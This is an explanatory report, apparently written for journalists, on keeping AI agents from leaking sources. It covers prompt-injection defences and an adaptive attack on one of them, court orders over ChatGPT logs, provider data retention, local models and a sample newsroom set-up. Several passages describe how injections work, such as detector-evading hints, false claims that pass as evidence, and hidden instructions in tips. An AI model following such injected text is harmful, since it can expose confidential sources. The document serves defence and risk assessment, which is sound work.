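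On these figures, Twin Agent stops nearly all the attacks and loses almost no utility. Some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look, though. The version with no communication fixed no bugs because its privileged agent received no information from the bug reports. The table also leaves out Jacob and colleagues' typed answers, which would have been a more useful comparison, particularly since the two research teams overlap.

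The test also put CaMeL at a disadvantage. To save computing time, the researchers gave its planner only three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten, which they report reduced its utility from about 35% to 30.9%. This accounts for part of the gap in the table, but Twin Agent would still have completed far more tasks if CaMeL had scored 35%.

The average for AgentDojo also hides a large loss on one kind of task:

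| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| Travel | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 56.2% |

On Slack, Twin Agent completed 14 of the 21 tasks, five fewer than the ordinary agent. It completed six more than the ordinary agent in the other three settings combined, so its average was slightly higher. Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter, cleaner context may help the agent, which could explain the gains. With so few tasks in each setting, chance could also account for some of them. For a newsroom that works mainly in Slack, the Slack result is more relevant than the average.

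Twin Agent also cost about twice as much per task as the ordinary agent in the bug-fixing test, at limits of 50 and 100 characters.

### An attack designed for the hints

The attacks in the main table were not designed to beat Twin Agent, so Hu and colleagues built an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing version. They first ran an automated search for short hints that would pass the detector and make the Safe Agent carry out a harmful action. They then added text to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word, and it did so every time.

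The design allowed for this complete failure of the Explore Agent. The remaining protection came from the length limit, the detector and the Safe Agent's resistance to short injections. Hostile hints passed the detector at least once in 57 of 232 runs, and in 11 runs the Safe Agent eventually took the harmful action, an attack success rate of 4.7%.

The successful attacks took several steps, and none of the hints worked when the researchers tested only the Safe Agent's next action. In one failure they describe, a hint claimed that a file was missing a piece of text it needed. The Safe Agent correctly began by looking for evidence but ended up making the change the attacker wanted. A false claim can therefore be more effective than an open command, and a detector that looks for commands may miss it.

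Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failed cases five times each, and none of the 55 new attack attempts succeeded. They conclude that the failures were random. This is plausible, but random failures still matter because an attacker can also try again. If the true success rate were 4.7%, all 55 attempts would fail about 7% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

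A stronger attack might also do better. To limit costs, the researchers did not optimise the hints over a whole multi-step task, although all the successful attacks occurred in such tasks. They acknowledge that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee.

### Measured resistance and a guarantee

A low attack success rate can reflect a good boundary, a strong model or a weak test. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which an assistant running on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 kept its secrets through 6,000 hostile emails. The assistant had no boundary of the kind these designs provide. It was able to reply to the emails, but its instructions told it not to reply or reveal the secrets.

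This is good evidence that the model resists prompt injection, with some reservations. At first the assistant processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, the assistant had also recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. A reporter's assistant would normally have no such warning. Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, but suspects that a weaker model would have done worse.

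*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked results for several agent designs. One is a guarantee about a particular plan in a two-model agent with CaMeL's tags. It holds for every possible quarantined model, so it would hold even if an attacker chose all of that model's answers. Testing could not establish this, however many attack emails failed, because the next one might succeed.

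The guarantee still depends on what the attacker can observe. In this example, the software blocks a reply because it contains information from private notes. An attacker who can see the contents of the blocked request may learn something about the notes, but seeing only which tool the software blocked is harmless. A newsroom that logs blocked emails should therefore protect the log as carefully as the emails.

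Typed answers can guarantee that no free text from a stranger reaches the privileged model if the software enforces the types and the limits are tight enough, but an answer may still be false. Twin Agent lets an assistant do more kinds of work than typed answers do, but its safety depends on how the Safe Agent and the detector respond to text an attacker may have chosen.

An occasional bad hint may be acceptable if the assistant only produces a draft that the reporter will read and can throw away, but not if the assistant can send a source's documents to anyone. A developer could let hints guide the search and the drafting, while separate software sends the result only to one editor's fixed address. No hint could then change the address, but a hostile one might still put the wrong document in the draft, so the reporter would need to check the attachment before it went out.

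## Chat records in court and material kept off cloud services

Typed answers, sealed variables and closed exits limit what an attacker can do with an assistant, but the provider can still keep the chats. In 2025, at the request of news organisations, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' chats and hand some of them over.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products. Other news organisations joined the case, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record its conversations, as evidence of how it used their journalism. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to.

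In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it still hadn't said whether it would keep those chats without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even where a privacy law might require deletion. Three days later she denied OpenAI's motion to reconsider. MediaPost's *Lawsuit Fatigue* (2025) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order that summer.

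When someone deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025, it disappeared from their view as usual, but OpenAI kept a copy. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. A reporter who never opened ChatGPT could therefore have been affected through another company's research tool. The Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt. Customers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their chats.

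The two sides later agreed to end this duty as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI says the remaining material is limited data from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team can open.

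The agreement also makes an exception for accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains that the plaintiffs chose. OpenAI must keep preserving the output of these accounts, wherever the users are. Many of the domains are news sites, including that of the Deccan Herald, an Indian daily. Some people who work for news outlets may therefore have gone longer than other users without being able to delete their chats.

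### Twenty million conversations

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million consumer conversations, after removing information that identified the users. OpenAI had drawn them at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The order did not affect business, education or API customers. The deleted chats were a separate matter, and OpenAI had said in October that it was not handing those over "at this time".

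OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' claims, and said the plaintiffs conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and produce those instead. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected this on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

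Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the reasoning. Conversations that don't involve the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. This makes sense, because measuring how often ChatGPT replaces a news site also requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't. Wang also considered privacy, relying on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the evidence.

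These safeguards reduce the risk to reporters but don't remove it. If the total was 20 billion conversations, each had a one in 1,000 chance of being selected, and a user with 500 conversations had about a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample. Even with names removed, a chat that describes the only night engineer at a small power station could identify that source to anyone who knows the station. The protective order does restrict what the plaintiffs' side can do with such a chat.

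Newspapers depend on confidentiality, so their request for strangers' private chats is uncomfortable. They had a serious reason, since OpenAI held the evidence and was deleting some of it. OpenAI also benefits from presenting a dispute about evidence as a fight for its users' privacy. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the Times of trying to invade people's privacy.

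Other AI companies face similar demands. Wang cited a California case in which music publishers sued Anthropic and a judge ordered the company to produce an entire sample of five million records.

### When a client asks Claude for help

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to outline his defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. He entered some information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording these chats. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of obtaining legal advice.

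Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the privilege claim, on what he believed was a new question for US courts. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It was less clear whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have counted as the lawyers' agent.

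Heppner also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't apply because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner gave up any privilege over his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude. This may matter most to ordinary clients, because someone who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot for an explanation could lose protection for the letter's contents.

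One objection to the finding on confidentiality is that courts generally don't deny protection to a client's emails to a lawyer just because email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages in response to legal demands. A business contract that forbids training and disclosure would weaken this part of the ruling further. But Claude still wouldn't be a lawyer, and Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services on which employees ask legal questions. It suggests setting up such chatbots as agents of the company's lawyers, who would supervise their use.

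The law remains unsettled, because one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind others. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district that took a broader view of work product. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call his ruling flawed and argue that it threatens access to legal help. They think a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose the privilege under it. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, think Rakoff probably got privilege right. They note that courts have considered work-product protection for people who represent themselves. Such a person seems to have a stronger claim to it than Heppner did, because nobody else is preparing the case.

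### Lawyers who use agents

Lawyers have to protect their clients' information whether or not it is privileged. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. The opinion predates most use of agents in legal work.

LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, a commentary for lawyers and not a bar ruling, applies the American Bar Association's Model Rules on competence (1.1), confidentiality (1.6) and supervision (5.1 and 5.3) to agents. It expects courts and disciplinary bodies to extend the rules on supervising human assistants to software. If malicious instructions in an invoice made an agent forward a client's letters, it expects them to ask whether the lawyer had assessed the risk, limited the agent's authority, monitored it and responded properly afterwards.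 The commentary also says that the duty of confidentiality "focuses on the result, not the mechanism", which seems too strict. Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure, so a careful lawyer whose agent leaked client information would not necessarily have broken the rule.

LLRX recommends a version of least privilege in which the agent is not allowed to send or delete anything on its own. It also advises preserving logs. Logs help a lawyer find out what went wrong, but an opponent may also demand them, so a firm should decide how long it needs them.

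### Reporters have different protections

Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover what a source tells a reporter. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that reporters have no constitutional right to withhold their sources' identities from a grand jury. Most states have shield laws that protect sources to varying degrees, but these don't bind federal prosecutors. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 restricts government searches for journalists' work materials but makes exceptions, including some cases where the journalist is a suspect.

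None of these laws was written with chatbots in mind, and it is unclear how far they protect chats that an AI company holds. A prosecutor might use Rakoff's reasoning to argue that a reporter who uploaded a source's message had already disclosed it. That reasoning applies only weakly to shield laws, which mainly protect a source's identity and don't depend on a relationship with a licensed professional. But a court might disagree, so a reporter would be taking a risk by relying on this distinction.

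The reporter may also not get the chance to object. When prosecutors demand records from a newspaper, its lawyers can object before anyone sees them. When the demand goes to an AI company, that company first decides whether to contest it, and a court can sometimes forbid it from telling the customer. A company that does object may still lose, as OpenAI did when it fought the news organisations over its users' chats.

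### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

How much a court can obtain depends on what the provider still has. The main rules for consumers are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic's business terms are in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*. OpenAI's business terms below are those it described in 2025.

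| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| De-identified copies of consumer chats | May remain after deletion | Up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts, unless flagged |
| Business chats | Administrators choose the period on Enterprise and Edu; up to 30 days after deletion | Until deletion or the organisation's own limit, then up to 30 days |
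| API, standard terms | 30 days | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| API, zero retention | Not stored | Not stored, but the most capable models normally require 30 days |

Both companies keep material longer when the law requires it, as the 2025 order did. Anthropic also keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violating its rules, and keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven years. A reporter investigating weapons sales or online fraud might trigger such a flag.

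Neither turning off training nor disconnecting an app deletes anything from the chat history. If ChatGPT has used a reporter's email in a conversation, the data stays there until the reporter deletes the conversation, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic's standard zero-retention policy applies to eligible uses of its API, not to the ordinary chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans. Some API features are also excluded. Uploaded files can remain until the customer deletes them, batches of requests can remain for 29 days, and data from code that Claude runs can remain for up to 30 days. The policy also doesn't bind other companies' tools, or websites that record which pages the assistant fetched.

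Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30-day retention of chats with its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, so the company has to keep them long enough to do that. Staff can't read the chats by default and can review flagged ones only through a system that logs their access. The safety argument is reasonable, but a court could order Anthropic to preserve those 30 days of chats, much as Wang ordered OpenAI to do.

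By contrast, OpenAI was working with early customers in August to test a system that would send the company a narrow warning signal without revealing the chats behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The chats would stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI offers neither this system nor zero retention on its consumer plans.

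Anthropic then announced a similar arrangement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing activity data in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems look for misuse and warn the customer's staff. If the customer is a newspaper, a legal demand for the stored chats would more likely go to the newspaper, whose lawyers could contest it. But the newspaper would still have the records, and a court could order it to produce them. Freelancers on consumer plans can't store their chats this way.

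### Running the model on one's own computer

A reporter who uses an online service to transcribe a recorded interview with a source gives the provider the audio. The provider also receives what the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes as a large amount of other data, such as the reporter's account details, internet address and upload time. A legal demand could force the provider to hand over all of it.

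The reporter could instead download a transcription model once, disconnect the laptop from the internet, and process the recording there. No AI company then has the audio, so nobody can obtain it from one. The same applies to language models run locally through programs such as Ollama and GPT4All, which the foundation suggests. In *Should AI Write My Headline?*, Navaroli (2026) considers a local language model the least risky option for unpublished drafts. Some newsrooms forbid staff to put such drafts into public chatbots.

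Local models take more work to set up, and those that fit on a laptop are less capable than the best commercial ones. The lower capability may not matter for a transcript or a short summary, but it matters more for finding contradictions across thousands of leaked pages, where a missed document could damage the story. Navaroli and the foundation also mention encrypted chat services, which may be easier to use. In practice, a model needs readable text, so the user has to trust how the service handles that text during processing.

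Users can easily mistake a cloud service for a local one. Claude Code and Cowork can run on the user's computer, but the Claude model that processes the text runs elsewhere. The same is true of OpenClaw when its owner connects it to a commercial model, as Cheng and Tsao did. When business customers run Claude Code or Cowork sessions on their own machines, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years unless the organisation sets a shorter limit or has zero retention for those sessions.

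A reporter can check whether the model runs on the computer by disconnecting the internet and seeing if the program still works. But the program could send a copy or a usage report when the connection returns, so the reporter should also check its settings for syncing and diagnostics. The recording may also have leaked before transcription began if the phone that made it backs up automatically to a cloud account.

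### What a local agent can still leak

A local model can follow a stranger's instructions just as a cloud model can. If an agent built on it can read private files and open web pages, all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are still present, and a tip containing malicious instructions could make the agent leak a source's name. The smaller models that fit on a laptop may also be easier to fool.

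An agent can also expose a source even when no one is attacking it. If a reporter asks it to check a whistleblower's account, it might search the web for the whistleblower's name and employer. The search company would have a record linking those search terms to the reporter's internet connection, and a court could demand that record. A local model that handles confidential files should therefore have no web search or connected accounts. A separate assistant without access to the files can do any background research on the web, using questions the reporter has checked for identifying details.

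### When someone takes the computer

Prosecutors got Heppner's chats from his home, not from Anthropic. A local model would not have kept such documents from investigators if he had saved them. Journalists face this risk too. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and seized her devices. Any computer or phone that holds confidential work poses this risk, whether or not it runs an AI model.

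An assistant can make a seized laptop more revealing. Chat histories may contain the reporter's questions about a source, which show what the reporter suspected and when. A memory feature may combine details about people and relationships from hundreds of messages into one summary. Some programs index the user's files for search, and the indexed text may remain after the reporter deletes the original.

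The reporter can reduce this by turning off memory and chat history, deleting transcripts that are no longer needed, and checking that the program doesn't keep its own copy of each uploaded file. Disk encryption helps too, especially if the computer is switched off when someone takes it. Encryption won't help if the reporter has to unlock the computer, and US courts disagree about when the government can require that.

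A newsroom should choose its deletion schedule before any dispute arises. Once it expects a lawsuit or knows of a legal demand, deleting relevant records can lead to sanctions or criminal charges. It may also have to suspend routine deletion, as OpenAI did in May 2025.

Keeping the only copy on a reporter's own device still has one legal advantage over leaving it with a provider. The reporter is likely to notice when investigators seize the device, so the newspaper's lawyers can ask a court to limit what investigators may read. If investigators get the same material from an AI company, the reporter may not find out until much later.

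## Newsrooms: guidance, practice and a worked set-up

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit that trains journalists in digital security, advises them to avoid using AI agents on any device or network that accesses, shares or stores highly sensitive information. The foundation gives this advice in the last of three guides it published in 2026, because it thinks nobody is likely to solve prompt injection soon, if ever.

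Journalists with less to protect may use an agent, preferably from a company that follows industry best practice and explains how it deals with such attacks. But they should never give it access to a system containing private information they wouldn't want the provider to see, and they shouldn't connect any account whose abuse could seriously harm their reputation. This rules out a reporter's mailbox, which contains private information. It also rules out a newspaper's public social media account, even if it contains nothing private, because an agent could post something false in the newspaper's name.

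Read literally, the word "network" rules out agents in most newsrooms, where reporters' laptops and the shared drive are on the same network. One reason to be this strict is that an agent working in a browser on the office network might be able to open internal pages that don't ask for a password. A newsroom can still follow the rule by running the agent on a dedicated laptop, on a guest network that can't reach the office's other machines.

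### Assistants that come with the computer

Apple Intelligence, Copilot in Windows and Gemini on Android are built into the operating system, so a reporter may have one without choosing it. The foundation thinks they carry the same risks as agents and suggests that anyone with highly sensitive data on a device avoid them wherever possible.

Apple Intelligence, Copilot and Gemini differ in where users' data goes. Apple processes most basic requests on the device and says it can't see the more complex ones it sends to its servers. Copilot and Gemini send significant amounts of data to servers that Microsoft and Google can access. Users can turn off Apple Intelligence fairly easily and can revoke some of Copilot's access, but Gemini is much harder to remove from an Android phone, which is a good reason not to photograph confidential documents with one.

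Office software raises a similar problem. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out in its second guide that one click on an AI button can expose the whole text of a Google Doc. Many journalists switch between a newsroom's paid Google account and a personal one without realising that different privacy rules apply. Google appears not to train its models on data from the paid accounts, but it may train on some data from personal ones. In May 2025 the Press Freedom Defense Fund offered journalists a 45-minute webinar on switching off AI features in Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Zoom and Adobe's programs (*Safeguarding Journalism in the AI Era*, 2025).

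The Freedom of the Press Foundation is less worried about prompt injection in stand-alone chatbots. Its *Using AI safely as a journalist* describes the damage as relatively well contained, because most of these tools aren't designed to act on their own or connect to other systems. The distinction between chatbots and agents is disappearing, however. In September 2026 Anthropic began making its agent's functions available from any Claude conversation, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A newsroom that permits "chatbots" and forbids "agents" may find that a single product now falls under both rules.

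### Writing rules by information and tool

In a column for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, its deputy director of digital security, Martin Shelton, answered a reader who wanted to update a newsroom's security policy. He recommended listing the kinds of information that staff may not put into each category of AI tool, because products change too quickly for a list of product names to stay useful. Risky information includes staff members' home addresses, contractors' tax documents, passwords, and recordings or transcripts of sources.

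The policy should also spell out any exceptions. For example, a newsroom might ban confidential documents from cloud services but allow staff to process them with a model on their own computer. Shelton wants the policy to state what technical support, training or money staff will get. This matters because a reporter who can't get the local program to work before a deadline will be tempted to use the cloud service.

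Shelton's list covers what goes into a tool, but an agent can also cause harm through what it can do. *The S in LLM stands for security*, a July newsletter by Shelton for Freedom of the Press Foundation, also tells users to "isolate what [the tools] can access" and decide what they may connect to them. A policy for agents needs to list both what goes into them and what they can access or connect to.

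### What a newsroom would give up

The foundation acknowledges that agents could help journalists search public sources, prepare for interviews and monitor a beat. In a study summarised by CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, eight investigative journalists in Germany wanted tools to watch several websites, collect local-government records, track changes to pages, and make the results searchable.

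Nearly all of this work uses public material, so a newsroom can do it on a separate laptop without breaking the foundation's rule. The same is true of some much larger jobs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's investigation of doctors' sexual misconduct, which CNTI describes, didn't require a connection to anyone's mailbox. The newspaper used machine learning to narrow over 100,000 regulatory documents to some 6,000 that probably described such cases.

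The rule is harder to work with when an investigation combines public and private material. The German journalists also wanted to extract information from leaks. An agent that could read a leaked contract, look up each company in it and compare the directors with a reporter's notes would save days of work, but it would also have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Under the foundation's rule, a person has to copy the company names from the leak into the web search, and it is worth having a person decide which names are safe to search for anyway.

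Large newsrooms can recover some of the convenience by building their own tools, though few newsrooms could afford to do what the New York Times has done. More than 100 of its journalists put about 4,500 questions to its Epstein Files Engine between 9 February and mid-June, according to *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The newspaper has since combined this kind of document analysis with archive search and stylebook checks in an internal tool called News Agent.

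### An hour of training at the Howard Center

The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, at Arizona State University, was more enthusiastic. Its *I onboarded a team of journalists to Claude Cowork* describes a one-hour workshop in which a trainer introduced seven colleagues to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. They used it for web scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). The trainer chose this task because it is tedious, ordinary chatbots usually can't do it, and invented facts are less of a risk than in other uses.

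It was also a good choice for security, since the task needed no private data. Setting up took most of the group more than half an hour, but everyone finished the exercise. A separate test also used public data. The trainer had Cowork and OpenAI's Codex analyse the tax filings of Arizona's 20 largest nonprofits.

The word "agent" alarmed one colleague, whom the article calls Isla, and she wondered whether the tool would access her email or Google Drive. Cowork can't use either through a connector unless she links it. But the workshop used Claude's Chrome extension, which could have opened her email as a web page if she was signed in to Google and allowed the site. Her worry was reasonable, and a Chrome profile with no logins would have removed most of the risk.

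A few weeks later, the trainer interviewed five of the colleagues. One was regularly using Cowork to collect tax data. Isla had tried it on dozens of public records, found the results unimpressive and stopped. Mark Greenblatt, the centre's executive editor, had used it to rescue a corrupted document that he had spent hours editing. Uses like this are helpful, but they also extend an agent's access from public records to a newsroom's own files.

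Some journalists want to go much further. *Pulling up the journalism drawbridge* (Mendel, 2026) discusses an award-winning technology reporter who hopes never to read another pitch from a public relations firm. The reporter plans to let Claude Duet, a more independent agent that Anthropic released as a preview in October, handle them instead. Mendel worries about what this will do to the industry. The plan would also expose an agent to a steady supply of email from strangers.

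### What Cowork can reach

Cowork runs tasks in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, which can't reach the user's home or office network. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude can read or do through the access its user has granted.

Through Anthropic's desktop app, Claude can read, change and permanently delete files, but only in folders the user has connected. It must ask before permanently deleting anything. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a dedicated working folder and keeping backups. The folder limits don't apply to "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate programs on the screen. With it, Claude can change or delete files elsewhere on the computer without the usual deletion prompt, so a newsroom with confidential files should leave the feature off.

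Connectors are more complicated. Claude can open whatever the user can open in the linked service. Each of a connector's tools has one of four settings, but what the setting does also depends on the mode Claude is working in, as a table in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains:

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
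| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

The name "Needs approval" is misleading because in Auto mode the tool usually runs without anyone's approval. Anthropic is making Auto the default on every paid plan except Enterprise. "Always ask" is safer, but it covers only one tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another. "Blocked" is the only setting that doesn't depend on somebody paying attention.

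On business plans, an owner can block a tool for the whole organisation, and staff can't override the block. Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. A newsroom that does this should also stop Claude from opening webmail in its browser, because Claude might still be able to send messages there by clicking "Send".

Cowork's own browser remembers logins, so a reporter who signs in to a court database for one task leaves that login available to every later task on that computer. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* strongly advises against using the browser to manage or act on sensitive information, including other people's personal data. Investigative reporters handle such data all the time, so taking this advice literally would rule out using the browser for much of their work. Limiting it to records that are already public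 seems a sensible compromise.

Business plans also let an administrator restrict which sites Claude's code can contact. This covers fewer of the ways data can leave than ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the restriction doesn't apply to web search, page fetching, connectors or Claude in Chrome, so an administrator has to deal with those separately.

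Memory can carry information between tasks that a user meant to keep separate. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, what Claude remembers from a user's chats is available in Cowork tasks that run in the cloud, and details from those tasks carry back to the chats. If a reporter names a source in a chat on Monday, the name could be in Claude's context while it reads strangers' web pages on Tuesday. The user can turn memory off for a task, but only before sending the first message.

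These permissions also change quickly. When Anthropic introduced Cowork in January 2026, it ran on the user's own computer. In July, Anthropic added tools that let Claude send email and change mailbox settings in Microsoft 365, if an administrator enables them. On 6 October, it moved all new Cowork tasks on individual plans to its own servers and removed the local option, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. A newsroom rule from January that allowed Cowork because it ran locally would have been out of date by October. Business customers can still choose local sessions, though Claude's model runs in the cloud either way.

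### What newsrooms' published rules cover

Published rules about agents or connected accounts seem to be rare. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) collects advice from people at Bloomberg, Reuters, the Wall Street Journal, Axios and several other news organisations. They mostly discuss accuracy, labelling, training and human oversight, and none of them describes a rule about which accounts an agent may use.

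A few come close. The Wall Street Journal explains to staff why they should use business versions of AI tools, and in July it was about to draft rules for "vibe coding", in which journalists have AI write software for them. Each month, a committee at Reuters reviews the tools that staff use and build, and it can shut any of them down. The *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* at The Stanford Daily, Stanford University's student newspaper, is more specific. It prohibits staff from sharing confidential source documents or identifiable information with a language model or AI coding tool. Many coding tools are agents, so the rule covers some agents, but it limits the data they receive, not the accounts they can use.

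Newsrooms may have stricter rules that they don't publish. Navaroli told CJR that internal policies often go into greater detail, and there is little reason to tell attackers exactly which accounts an agent can open.

Older research on newsroom policies suggests the same. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) reviewed 30 papers, three of which examined 97 policies between them. The policies emphasised transparency, human supervision and checking of outputs, but rarely if ever gave practical guidance on other companies' tools. In late 2024, about 80% of 221 journalists surveyed in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy, although CNTI thinks the figure has almost certainly changed since.

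A written policy may also have little effect. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, reports that journalists in Latin America often put their newsroom's information into personal AI accounts, including free ones, without oversight. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news outlet Zetland, told CJR that he doubts anyone ever looks at its policy. He relies on the newsroom's culture instead. Although culture can keep a reporter from inventing quotes, it can't stop an agent that has followed a hostile instruction. Some managers are now trying to build controls into the work itself, according to Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on the experience of 20 managers.

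### A set-up for an investigative desk

The following set-up is an illustration that no newsroom has tested. It assumes a desk with four reporters, an editor and some help from a developer, and divides the desk's work into four areas that share no accounts.

| Area | Data | Accounts | Actions | Exits | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web research | Public pages and records | A separate assistant account with no connectors or site logins | Search, read, and write to one folder | The open web and the provider | The reporter checks each question for identifying details |
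| Incoming tips | One tip at a time | Read-only access to the tips mailbox, held by a separate program | Choose one of eight labels | None for the model | The reporter reads a tip before acting on it |
| Confidential documents | Files for one investigation | None | Transcribe, search and summarise | No network; people carry files in and out | The editor approves anything that leaves |
| Publishing | A draft without details that identify sources | A business chat account with no connectors | Suggest edits and headlines | The provider | The editor makes the changes and publishes |

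Only the research area has an agent. It could be Cowork on its own laptop, connected to the guest network, with memory and computer use off. The desk should assume that anything on this laptop may leak, and use a new folder for each investigation so that one leak doesn't reveal everything the desk is working on.

In the tips area, a small program fetches the night's messages, turns them into plain text and gives each one to a fresh copy of a local model. The model has no tools and can answer only with one of eight labels, each combining one of four subjects with "urgent" or "not urgent". The program can connect only to the mail server. A source who could go to prison for contacting the newspaper shouldn't use email, so the desk should also offer an encrypted channel such as Signal.

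The confidential area is a laptop that never goes online and runs a local model. The built-in assistant should be off there too. The local model's summaries may still be wrong, so reporters need to check them against the original pages.

In the publishing area, the assistant can read only the text a reporter pastes into it. It has no login for the newspaper's website, so it can't publish anything. If a draft would identify a source even without naming them, the reporter can edit it on the offline laptop instead.

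### Where a hostile tip stops

Suppose this desk receives the twelfth tip from the reporter's inbox, which is about a planning dispute and contains a hidden instruction to forward a source's messages.

The program fetches the tip and gives it to the local model, which may well follow the instruction. But the model has no tool for searching or sending mail, and the source's messages aren't in this mailbox. If the model writes anything other than one of the eight labels, the program discards the answer and marks the tip for a person to read. At most, the attacker can get this one tip mislabeled.

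The reporter then reads the tip and wants to check the planning dispute. If the reporter pastes the whole tip into the research laptop, the hidden instruction reaches an agent that can browse the web and write files. The agent can't find the source's messages, because that laptop has no access to them, but it could send the attacker the contents of the research folder, which might reveal what the desk is investigating. Staff should therefore type their questions, which keeps the hidden instruction off the laptop, and never paste from a tip.

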